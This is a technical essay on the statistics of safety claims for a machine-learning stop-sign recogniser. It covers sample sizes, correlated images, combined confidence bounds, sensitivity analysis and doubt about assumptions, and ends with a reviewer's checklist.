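n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂,

where z depends on the chosen confidence. The system passes if p̂ is below the required rate minus d. For the stop-sign limit of 0.0015, a measured rate of 0.0009 and a margin of 0.0005, this takes about 54,500 images with a two-sided error of 0.0001. The rule breaks down when failures are very rare. With no observed failures, p̂ is zero and the formula requires no images at all, whereas the exact binomial calculation requires 6,136.

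The other rule starts from an expected true rate p that is half the required rate p₀:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

α is the chance of rejecting a recogniser with the expected rate, and β is the chance of accepting one whose rate equals the limit. For p₀ = 0.0015, α = 0.2 and β = 0.0001, the test needs about 49,600 images.

Developers can easily mix up the two errors, because Wiesbrock calls α the significance level, a term people usually associate with the strictness of a test, but the confidence that protects the public is 1 − β. Setting α to 0.0001 and β to 0.2 reduces the test to about 32,100 images, but it would then pass one in five recognisers whose miss rate is exactly at the limit.

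### What reweighting costs

Developers who already have a test set with the wrong mix can sort its images into the profile's classes and weight the results. Wiesbrock notes that weighting changes the statistical significance of the results. Suppose the testers took 50,000 images at night and 50,000 by day, and the recogniser missed 250 signs at night and 25 by day. With a night share of 10%, the right estimate is the weighted miss rate of 0.00095.

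The upper bound is less favourable. If the developer splits the permitted chance of error equally between night and day, the bounds are about 0.0063 at night and 0.0010 by day, and their weighted sum is 0.00155, just above the limit of 0.0015. A random sample of 100,000 images would contain 95 misses on average, and that many misses would give a bound of 0.00137. The reweighted test gives a higher bound because nine tenths of encounters with signs happen by day, but only half of the images show daytime scenes.

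Weighting also can't make up for conditions missing from the test data. If the data contain no images taken in snow, there is no measured failure rate to multiply by the share of demands that occur in snow. The developer then has to collect such images or count every demand in snow as a failure.

Even a correct weighted average may be unacceptable. Wiesbrock considers a detector of people on railway tracks that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with dark skin at twice that rate, but it misses people with light skin so rarely that the average meets the requirement. He argues that the limit should apply to each group separately, which requires a representative test within each group.

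### Estimating the profile from the images themselves

Dong and colleagues test altered versions of real images and derive the operational profile from the images themselves. They first compress each image into a short list of features, because there are far too many possible combinations of pixels. They then divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer, and weight each cell's failure rate by a probability estimated from the density of the collected data.

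Dong and colleagues assume that the collected data represent actual use, but concede that they may not, since developers often balance their training data deliberately. A profile estimated from a biased collection has the same bias. If half of the images show night scenes, the estimated profile will put half of all demands at night.

Most cells also contain no labelled data, so the method treats the model's most frequent answer in each of those cells as correct. A recogniser that misses the stop sign throughout such a cell would therefore score no failures there.

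In an artificial example with 62,500 cells, the method gives a failure rate of 0.0049, whereas an ordinary test of the same model gives 0.018. Dong and colleagues take this kind of gap as a sign that the model is robust to small changes. But if the test data represent actual use, the ordinary test estimates the failure rate more directly, and anyone arguing that the model is safe would have to explain why the method's result is nearly four times lower.

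The upper bound in this example is also doubtful. The formula adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimate. With the printed variance of 0.000004, the bound at 97.5% confidence should be about 0.0088, but the paper gives 0.0049. That figure is right only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations.

### Twenty images of one sign

Because successive images of one sign are not independent, they carry less information than the same number of separate trials. Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, following the statistician Leslie Kish, as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. For groups of equal size,

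design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of images per sign and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two images of the same sign. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent images that would be equally informative.

With 20 images per sign and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. A test of 100,000 images then contains as much information as about 9,500 independent ones. At a required rate of 0.0015, at most 2 misses are allowed in an independent sample of that size. Multiplying by the design effect gives a limit of about 21 misses in the full test, compared with 106 if all the images were independent.

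*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula is only approximate, because the design effect describes variance. It recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which the failure probability varies from group to group.

An extreme case shows how wrong the ordinary rule can be. Suppose the recogniser misses 0.15% of signs, and either detects a sign in all 20 images of it or misses it in all 20. The 100,000 images show 5,000 signs, of which it misses 7.5 on average. It passes the test, which allows 106 missed images, if it misses at most 5 signs. This happens in about 24% of tests, rather than at most one in 10,000.

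The design effect also applies to repeated labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses it for language models that judge the same item several times. With a correlation of 0.3 between judgements, 11 judgements carry less information than three independent ones.

### Counting signs or trips

The developer rarely knows the correlation, because estimating it takes many failures and a good recogniser produces few. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) therefore advises using the number of independent groups as the main measure of sample size. In the stop-sign test, this means counting 5,000 signs rather than 100,000 images. Even if the recogniser misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.0018, above the limit of 0.0015. The test needs at least 6,136 signs, however many images there are of each.

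Counting signs instead of images also corrects a bias, because a slow approach produces more images than a fast one. Suppose half of all approaches are slow, and the recogniser misses 0.001 of signs on slow approaches and 0.003 on fast ones. It then misses 0.002 of signs overall. If a slow approach produces 30 images and a fast one 10, and the recogniser misses a sign either in all of its images or in none, the miss rate per image is only 0.0015.

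The developer then has to decide what counts as missing a sign that appears in many images. In the braking example of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, one correct distance estimate in time is enough to stop the car, so the car fails to brake only if every image leads to an error. The probability of this failure can't exceed the error probability at any single point of the approach, however strongly the errors depend on each other. Testers can therefore use one image per sign, taken at a distance fixed in advance, if the recogniser needs only one detection. If it needs several, as Pai's does, they have to run it on whole approaches and count the signs it fails to confirm.

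Different signs from the same trip or vehicle may not be independent either, and even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each group contains many signs. If each vehicle contributes 100 signs and the correlation between them is 0.02, the design effect is about 3, so 100,000 signs provide as much information as about 33,600 independent ones.

Research on driving data already accounts for some of this grouping. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,019 images from 150 scenes, each about 20 seconds long. To calculate its uncertainty, it uses the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole scenes at random rather than single images. This is useful when the data contain enough failures. If the recogniser has missed no signs, every redrawn sample also contains no misses, and the method gives an upper bound of zero.

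For a strict safety claim, the developer should therefore decide what counts as one independent trial before collecting the data, and then collect as many trials as possible. If a dirty lens or a low sun could cause errors throughout a trip, the simplest plan is to take one randomly chosen stop sign from each of at least 6,136 trips, spread over many vehicles. Trips with more stop signs must have a proportionally higher chance of selection, because the target applies to signs rather than trips. Further images from the same trips are useful for finding faults, but the developer should not count them as trials.

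## Combining the estimates and finding the assumptions that matter

The final comparison with the target of 0.002 uses up to five estimates: the recogniser's failure rate, the out-of-scope exposure q, the share d of failures that the component flags, the share g of out-of-scope demands that the vehicle recognises, and the label-fault rate l. Any of them may be wrong, so the developer can be less sure of the combined result than of each estimate.

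### How much confidence a sum of bounds carries

Kläs and colleagues attach the same confidence level of 0.9999 to their result at every step, although each step adds another estimate. If the bounds on the failure rate and the exposure each have at most a one in 10,000 chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as two in 10,000. The combined confidence is then guaranteed to be only 0.9998, and with five such bounds it drops to 0.9995.

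This rule, the *union bound*, adds the chances of error, and it holds however the errors are related. Arguing that they are independent would gain almost nothing, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself five times is also 0.9995 to six decimal places. The true confidence may be higher, since one bound can be slightly too low while the others are high enough to compensate, but a developer who has promised 0.9999 can't rely on that.

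As with repeated checks of the exposure, the developer can solve this by dividing the permitted error of 0.0001 among the estimates before collecting the data. With four estimates, each gets 0.000025, which makes the tests only slightly harder to pass. A test without failures that has to support a rate of 0.0015 grows from 6,136 images to 7,060. The recogniser with 115 unflagged misses, which passed against a limit of 127 before any allowance for labels, would still pass if three estimates shared the error, because the limit falls only to 124. The shares needn't be equal, so the developer can give the largest one to the estimate that is most expensive to tighten.

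A Bayesian analysis can avoid dividing the permitted error between two bounds by calculating one distribution for the total. For example, the 115 unflagged misses in 100,000 test images can be combined with a fleet sample of 100,000 demands in which the vehicle failed to recognise five that were out of scope. Separate bounds, each with half the permitted error, are about 0.00163 and 0.00020, which add up to 0.00183. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand and the samples are independent, the total is below 0.00167 with a probability of 0.9999. The Bayesian figure is lower because adding the bounds allows for both samples greatly understating the true rates at once.

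The same distribution has an average of about 0.0012, which is the probability of failure on the next demand. A reader who mistakes this average for a bound at 0.9999 will think the component is about a quarter safer than the evidence supports.

### Does an expert's estimate have a confidence level?

In the statistical sense, it doesn't, because nobody can check how often an expert's cautious estimates of q are too low.

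The estimate can still enter a Bayesian calculation as a degree of belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of such cases because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. But honest degrees of belief are usually far below 0.9999. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, report an experiment in which 12 safety experts judged the failure probability of a safety function in four rounds, the last after a discussion among themselves. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% sure that it failed on fewer than one demand in 100. Yet the average failure probability implied by their answers was about one in 100, because the remaining 10% of their belief lay on much higher values.

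A developer who estimates q partly by judgement should therefore report a conditional result, such as "if at most 0.0005 of demands are out of scope, the component meets its target with a confidence of 0.9999". Readers can then allow for their own doubts about q.

### The published example in one table

The table shows the limits that Kläs and colleagues derive at each step, first with perfect labels and then with one label in a thousand wrong. Each count is the maximum number of misses allowed in a test of 100,000 images, whether or not the component flags them, at a confidence of 0.9999 for the test alone. The counts come from the exact binomial calculation with unrounded rates.

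| Included in the calculation | r, perfect labels | Permitted misses | r, l = 0.001 | Permitted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| Plus out-of-scope exposure | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Plus warnings about doubtful outputs | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| Plus the position check | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

The last figure for r, 0.0015, is too lenient. It still includes the 30% credit for warnings on failures that wrong labels hide, although nobody measured that credit on those failures.

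Suppose the component flags none of the hidden failures. At the published limit, it passes on 70% of the recorded misses without a warning, or about 0.00105 of in-scope demands. The hidden failures add 0.001, and unrecognised out-of-scope demands add 0.00025. The total is 0.0023, 15% above the target, even though the component has met its required test rate.

If we count unflagged misses directly instead, the limit on their rate is

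(p* − q × (1 − g)) / (1 − q) − l = 0.00175 − 0.001 = 0.00075.

A component whose rate is exactly at this limit would have 44 or fewer unflagged misses in 100,000 images with a probability of 0.00008, and 45 or fewer with a probability of 0.00014. The permitted error is 0.0001, so the test may contain at most 44 unflagged misses. The calculation now uses four estimates (the count, q, g and l). Dividing the permitted error equally among them allows 0.000025 for each and lowers the maximum count to 41, because the probability of 42 or fewer is 0.0000254, which is slightly too high. This assumes that the developer can support the same values of q, g and l at the stricter level.

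Correcting how the detection credit is used therefore matters far more than correcting the joint confidence. To have about a four-in-five chance of passing the test, the example's recogniser would have to let through no more than about 36 misses in 100,000 without a warning, less than a third of its present 115.

### Changing one input at a time

The corrected case, with its limit of 0.00075 and 44 permitted misses, is the starting point for finding out which inputs matter. The next table shows the effect of halving or doubling each input while the others stay fixed. The permitted error here applies only to the test, and the counts are again for 100,000 images.

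| Input | Better value | Permitted rate | Permitted misses | Worse value | Permitted rate | Permitted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p* | 0.004 | 0.00275 | 215 | 0.001 | below zero | none possible |
| Label-fault rate l | 0.0005 | 0.00125 | 85 | 0.002 | below zero | none possible |
| Exposure q | 0.00025 | 0.00087 | 54 | 0.001 | 0.00050 | 25 |
| Effective sample size | 200,000 | 0.00075 | 52 | 50,000 | 0.00075 | 32 |
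| Recognised share g | 0.99 | 0.00100 | 64 | 0.2475 | 0.00062 | 34 |
| Permitted error 1 − CL | 0.0002 | 0.00075 | 45 | 0.00005 | 0.00075 | 43 |

The limit on recorded misses is most sensitive to the target p* and the label-fault rate l. Halving p* or doubling l leaves no allowance for recorded misses, so even a perfect test result would be insufficient. The exposure has the next largest effect, although the position check reduces it by detecting about half of the out-of-scope demands. The confidence level matters far less. A tenfold change in the permitted error moves the limit only to 49 misses (at a confidence of 0.999) or 40 (at 0.99999). Reducing the limit to 25, as doubling q does, would require a permitted error of about two in 100 billion.

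The 0.9999 figure is the most impressive number in the calculation and attracts the least argument, but changing it to 0.999 or 0.99999 would alter the result by only a handful of misses. A reviewer's time is better spent on how many stop signs the annotators overlooked, because that number could decide whether the component passes.

Halving and doubling each input treats them all as equally uncertain, which they aren't. The target could be wrong by a factor of 40 if the vehicle's map lacks the same signs that the camera misses. The effective sample size could be wrong by a factor of ten if the test contains 20 similar images of each sign. In that case, 100,000 images are worth about 9,500 independent ones, but meeting a limit of 0.00075 takes at least 12,300 independent images, even with no unflagged misses. So the sample size, which ranks fourth in the table, can move to the top once the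 developer considers how wrong it might plausibly be. Only the confidence level can't be wrong, because someone chooses it.

Changing one input at a time also doesn't show how the inputs interact. With perfect labels, doubling q lowers the permitted misses from 127 to 105, a loss of about a sixth. With l at 0.001, the same change lowers them from 44 to 25, a loss of more than two fifths. Each deduction removes a larger share of the permitted misses when the others have already used up most of the target. A developer should therefore also try combinations of bad values. The BMW framework described by Werling and colleagues includes both local analysis (around one set of values) and global analysis (across their whole range).

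### Doubt about the assumptions

All the figures so far depend on the test images being representative of German traffic. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they aren't, perhaps because the fleet that collected them avoided a type of road that nobody thought to check. That chance is 100 times the statistical error of 0.0001. If the claim may be false whenever the sample is unrepresentative, the developer can be at most about 98.99% sure of it. Raising the confidence level to 0.99999 would make a failure-free test a quarter larger and bring the overall figure to 98.999%.

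Bloomfield and colleagues offer a way to convert such doubt into a failure probability. Suppose an expert is sure, except for a doubt of x, that the failure probability is below y. The least favourable distribution that fits this belief puts a probability of 1 − x exactly at y and the remaining x at certain failure. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy.

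This is the same worst-case reasoning that gave a small doubt about the exposure such a large effect earlier. For a bound of 0.002 and a doubt of 0.0001, the result is 0.0021, so the statistical error alone uses up a twentieth of the target. With a doubt of 0.01, the result is about 0.012, six times the target. If the doubt x exceeds 0.002, it is larger than the target on its own, so no test result can bring the worst case within the target.

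For a stricter target of one failure in 1,000 demands, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that an expert who claims a failure rate of one in 10,000 must be 99.91% sure of it. For a target of one in 100,000, the expert must be more than 99.999% sure, which they don't expect any real expert to express or anyone else to believe.

The obvious objection is that certain failure is an absurd worst case for the recogniser. If the test fleet avoided some country lanes, the recogniser wouldn't suddenly miss every stop sign in Germany. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their bound is conservative and say that more work is needed to establish by how much. They mention the alternative of assuming that the claim is wrong by no more than a factor of 100, but consider such an assumption harder to defend. The choice makes a great difference:

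| If the sample is unrepresentative, the failure probability is at most | Average with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|
| 0.02 (ten times the target) | 0.0022 |
| 0.2 (100 times the target) | 0.0040 |
| 1 (certain failure) | 0.0120 |

A developer who can justify the first row needs only a somewhat better test result. So it is worth looking for evidence of how bad the result could be if an assumption fails. A few hundred images from a source that collects them differently may be enough to rule out a miss rate of 0.02, though they are far too few to support a rate of 0.002.

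Such a second source, which safety engineers call a second "leg" of the argument, can also reduce the doubt itself. If two organisations each collect a sample with a 1% chance of being unrepresentative, and the causes are independent, both samples will be unrepresentative in only 1 case in 10,000. However, both organisations may use their cameras mainly in good weather, which would make both samples unrepresentative for the same reason. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the effect of adding legs as subtle and still under research.

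The other common response is to claim less than the evidence suggests. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, doubts about how the Sizewell B reactor's protection software had been developed led to a claim ten times weaker than it would otherwise have been. They also report that a study of computers in the British nuclear industry recommended that developers be "as confident as reasonably practicable", as a companion to the principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted the recommendation when they wrote, but it gives developers a reason to pay for checks that don't change the product, such as an independent review of how the images were collected.

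### Adding up doubts across the whole argument

The stop-sign claim rests on five assumptions of this kind: the developers never used the test images, the images represent German traffic, the labels are as good as estimated, the trials are independent, and traffic stays the same until the claim expires. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) applies the union bound to such lists, so the doubt in a claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the claims that support it. This bound is sound but often very conservative. If an assessor is 99.9% sure of each assumption, the total doubt can be as much as 0.5%, or 50 times the statistical error.

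*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through the same arithmetic for a fragment of a safety argument and finds that even 95% confidence in the top-level claim requires much more than 95% in every part. It also reports Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion that reliable absolute probabilities may often be unattainable in practice. This is another reason to state the stop-sign recogniser's 0.9999 as conditional on a list of assumptions rather than multiply it by guesses.

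*Subjective logic* is an attempt to do more with such guesses. It describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief, and uncertainty for whatever the evidence leaves open. In the usual version, n observations give an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2), and the rest is split between belief and disbelief in proportion to the numbers of successes and failures. The uncertainty is therefore 1 with no data and 0.083 with 22 observations. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) developed the approach for machine learning because a single score, such as an accuracy of 95%, doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

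*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) applies it to a network that detects people and vehicles in street scenes. The network found 65% of the 24,650 people in the validation images, but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The paper forms a separate opinion for each combination of conditions, then combines these with an opinion about how often each combination occurs. The overall detection rate stayed at 65%, but its uncertainty was 21 times higher than in the pooled count. By the formula above, that uncertainty corresponds to only about 1,150 observations of people. Across the four object types reported, uncertainty rose by a factor of 15 to 25.

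They conclude that the pooled figure may be overconfident. This is true if traffic can change, or if several people in one image count as separate trials. But if the trials are independent and drawn at random from the traffic in which the component will operate, a binomial bound on the pooled count already covers the uncertainty about the mixture, so this concern doesn't apply. The breakdown is still useful for deciding where to collect more images, but it depends on the starting assumption where data are scarce. Switching from a pessimistic assumption to an optimistic one raised the estimated detection rate in fog at dawn or dusk from 0.22 to 0.28, while barely changing it for clear days. The validation set contained only one truck in fog at night, which the network missed, yet the method estimated a detection rate of a third. An exact upper bound on the miss rate would be 1, which is safer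 to use.

Subjective logic can also describe a whole safety argument. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) assign an opinion to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and to every step between them. In their invented example, each step has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is 0.86. With weaker opinions about the evidence, it falls to 0.74. They also show that confidence in the top claim falls as confidence in an assumption falls. However, they enter the case labelled "full uncertainty" as complete disbelief, although the method is supposed to distinguish uncertainty from disbelief.

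There are serious objections to reading 0.86 as a probability of safety. The number assigned to each step is a judgement, and small changes to these numbers alter the result. The standard rules for combining opinions require separate bodies of evidence, and the authors concede that arguments often violate this by taking several measurements from one dataset. In the stop-sign case, the same test images supply both the failure rate and the share of failures that the component flags. The authors also note that the number of opinions grows with the size of the argument and that few practitioners use such methods. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) raises a more basic objection, that any score calculated from confidence values is subjective because those values are.

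The same paper is more helpful on where to look for doubt, which it divides into doubt about the context of a claim, about the evidence, and about the reasoning that connects them. For the recogniser, these could be an unclear boundary of "public streets in Germany", a biased collection of images, and a formula that credits warnings to failures nobody observed. The paper also separates statistical uncertainty from doubt about whether the evidence is complete and from ignorance of how the situation is structured. A confidence level of 0.9999 covers only the statistical uncertainty, and a larger sample would not correct a misplaced detection credit.

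### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who receives such a calculation can check it in roughly this order:

1. Find out which event the target counts, and per what unit. If a map or another sensor justifies a looser target, ask how often it fails on the signs that the camera misses.
2. Check that the exposure is a share of demands rather than of hours or kilometres, and that it comes with an expiry date. Separate the part that someone counted from the part that someone judged.
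3. Ask who had access to the test images before the test, how many versions of the component have taken it, and how many independent signs or trips the images show.
4. Recalculate the limit from the number of unflagged misses. For every credit, look for a measurement on the same kind of failure to which the developer applies it.
5. Ask how many real stop signs never entered the test set because annotators overlooked them, and how anyone would know.
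6. Add up the permitted errors of all the statistical bounds and compare the sum with the stated confidence level.
7. Repeat the calculation with each input at its worst plausible value, then with the two most doubtful ones together.
8. List the assumptions without a number. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites two conditions from the safety standard UL 4600 that apply here: evidence must support every claim, and the evidence must itself be valid. For each assumption that doesn't meet them, ask how high the failure rate could be if it were false.
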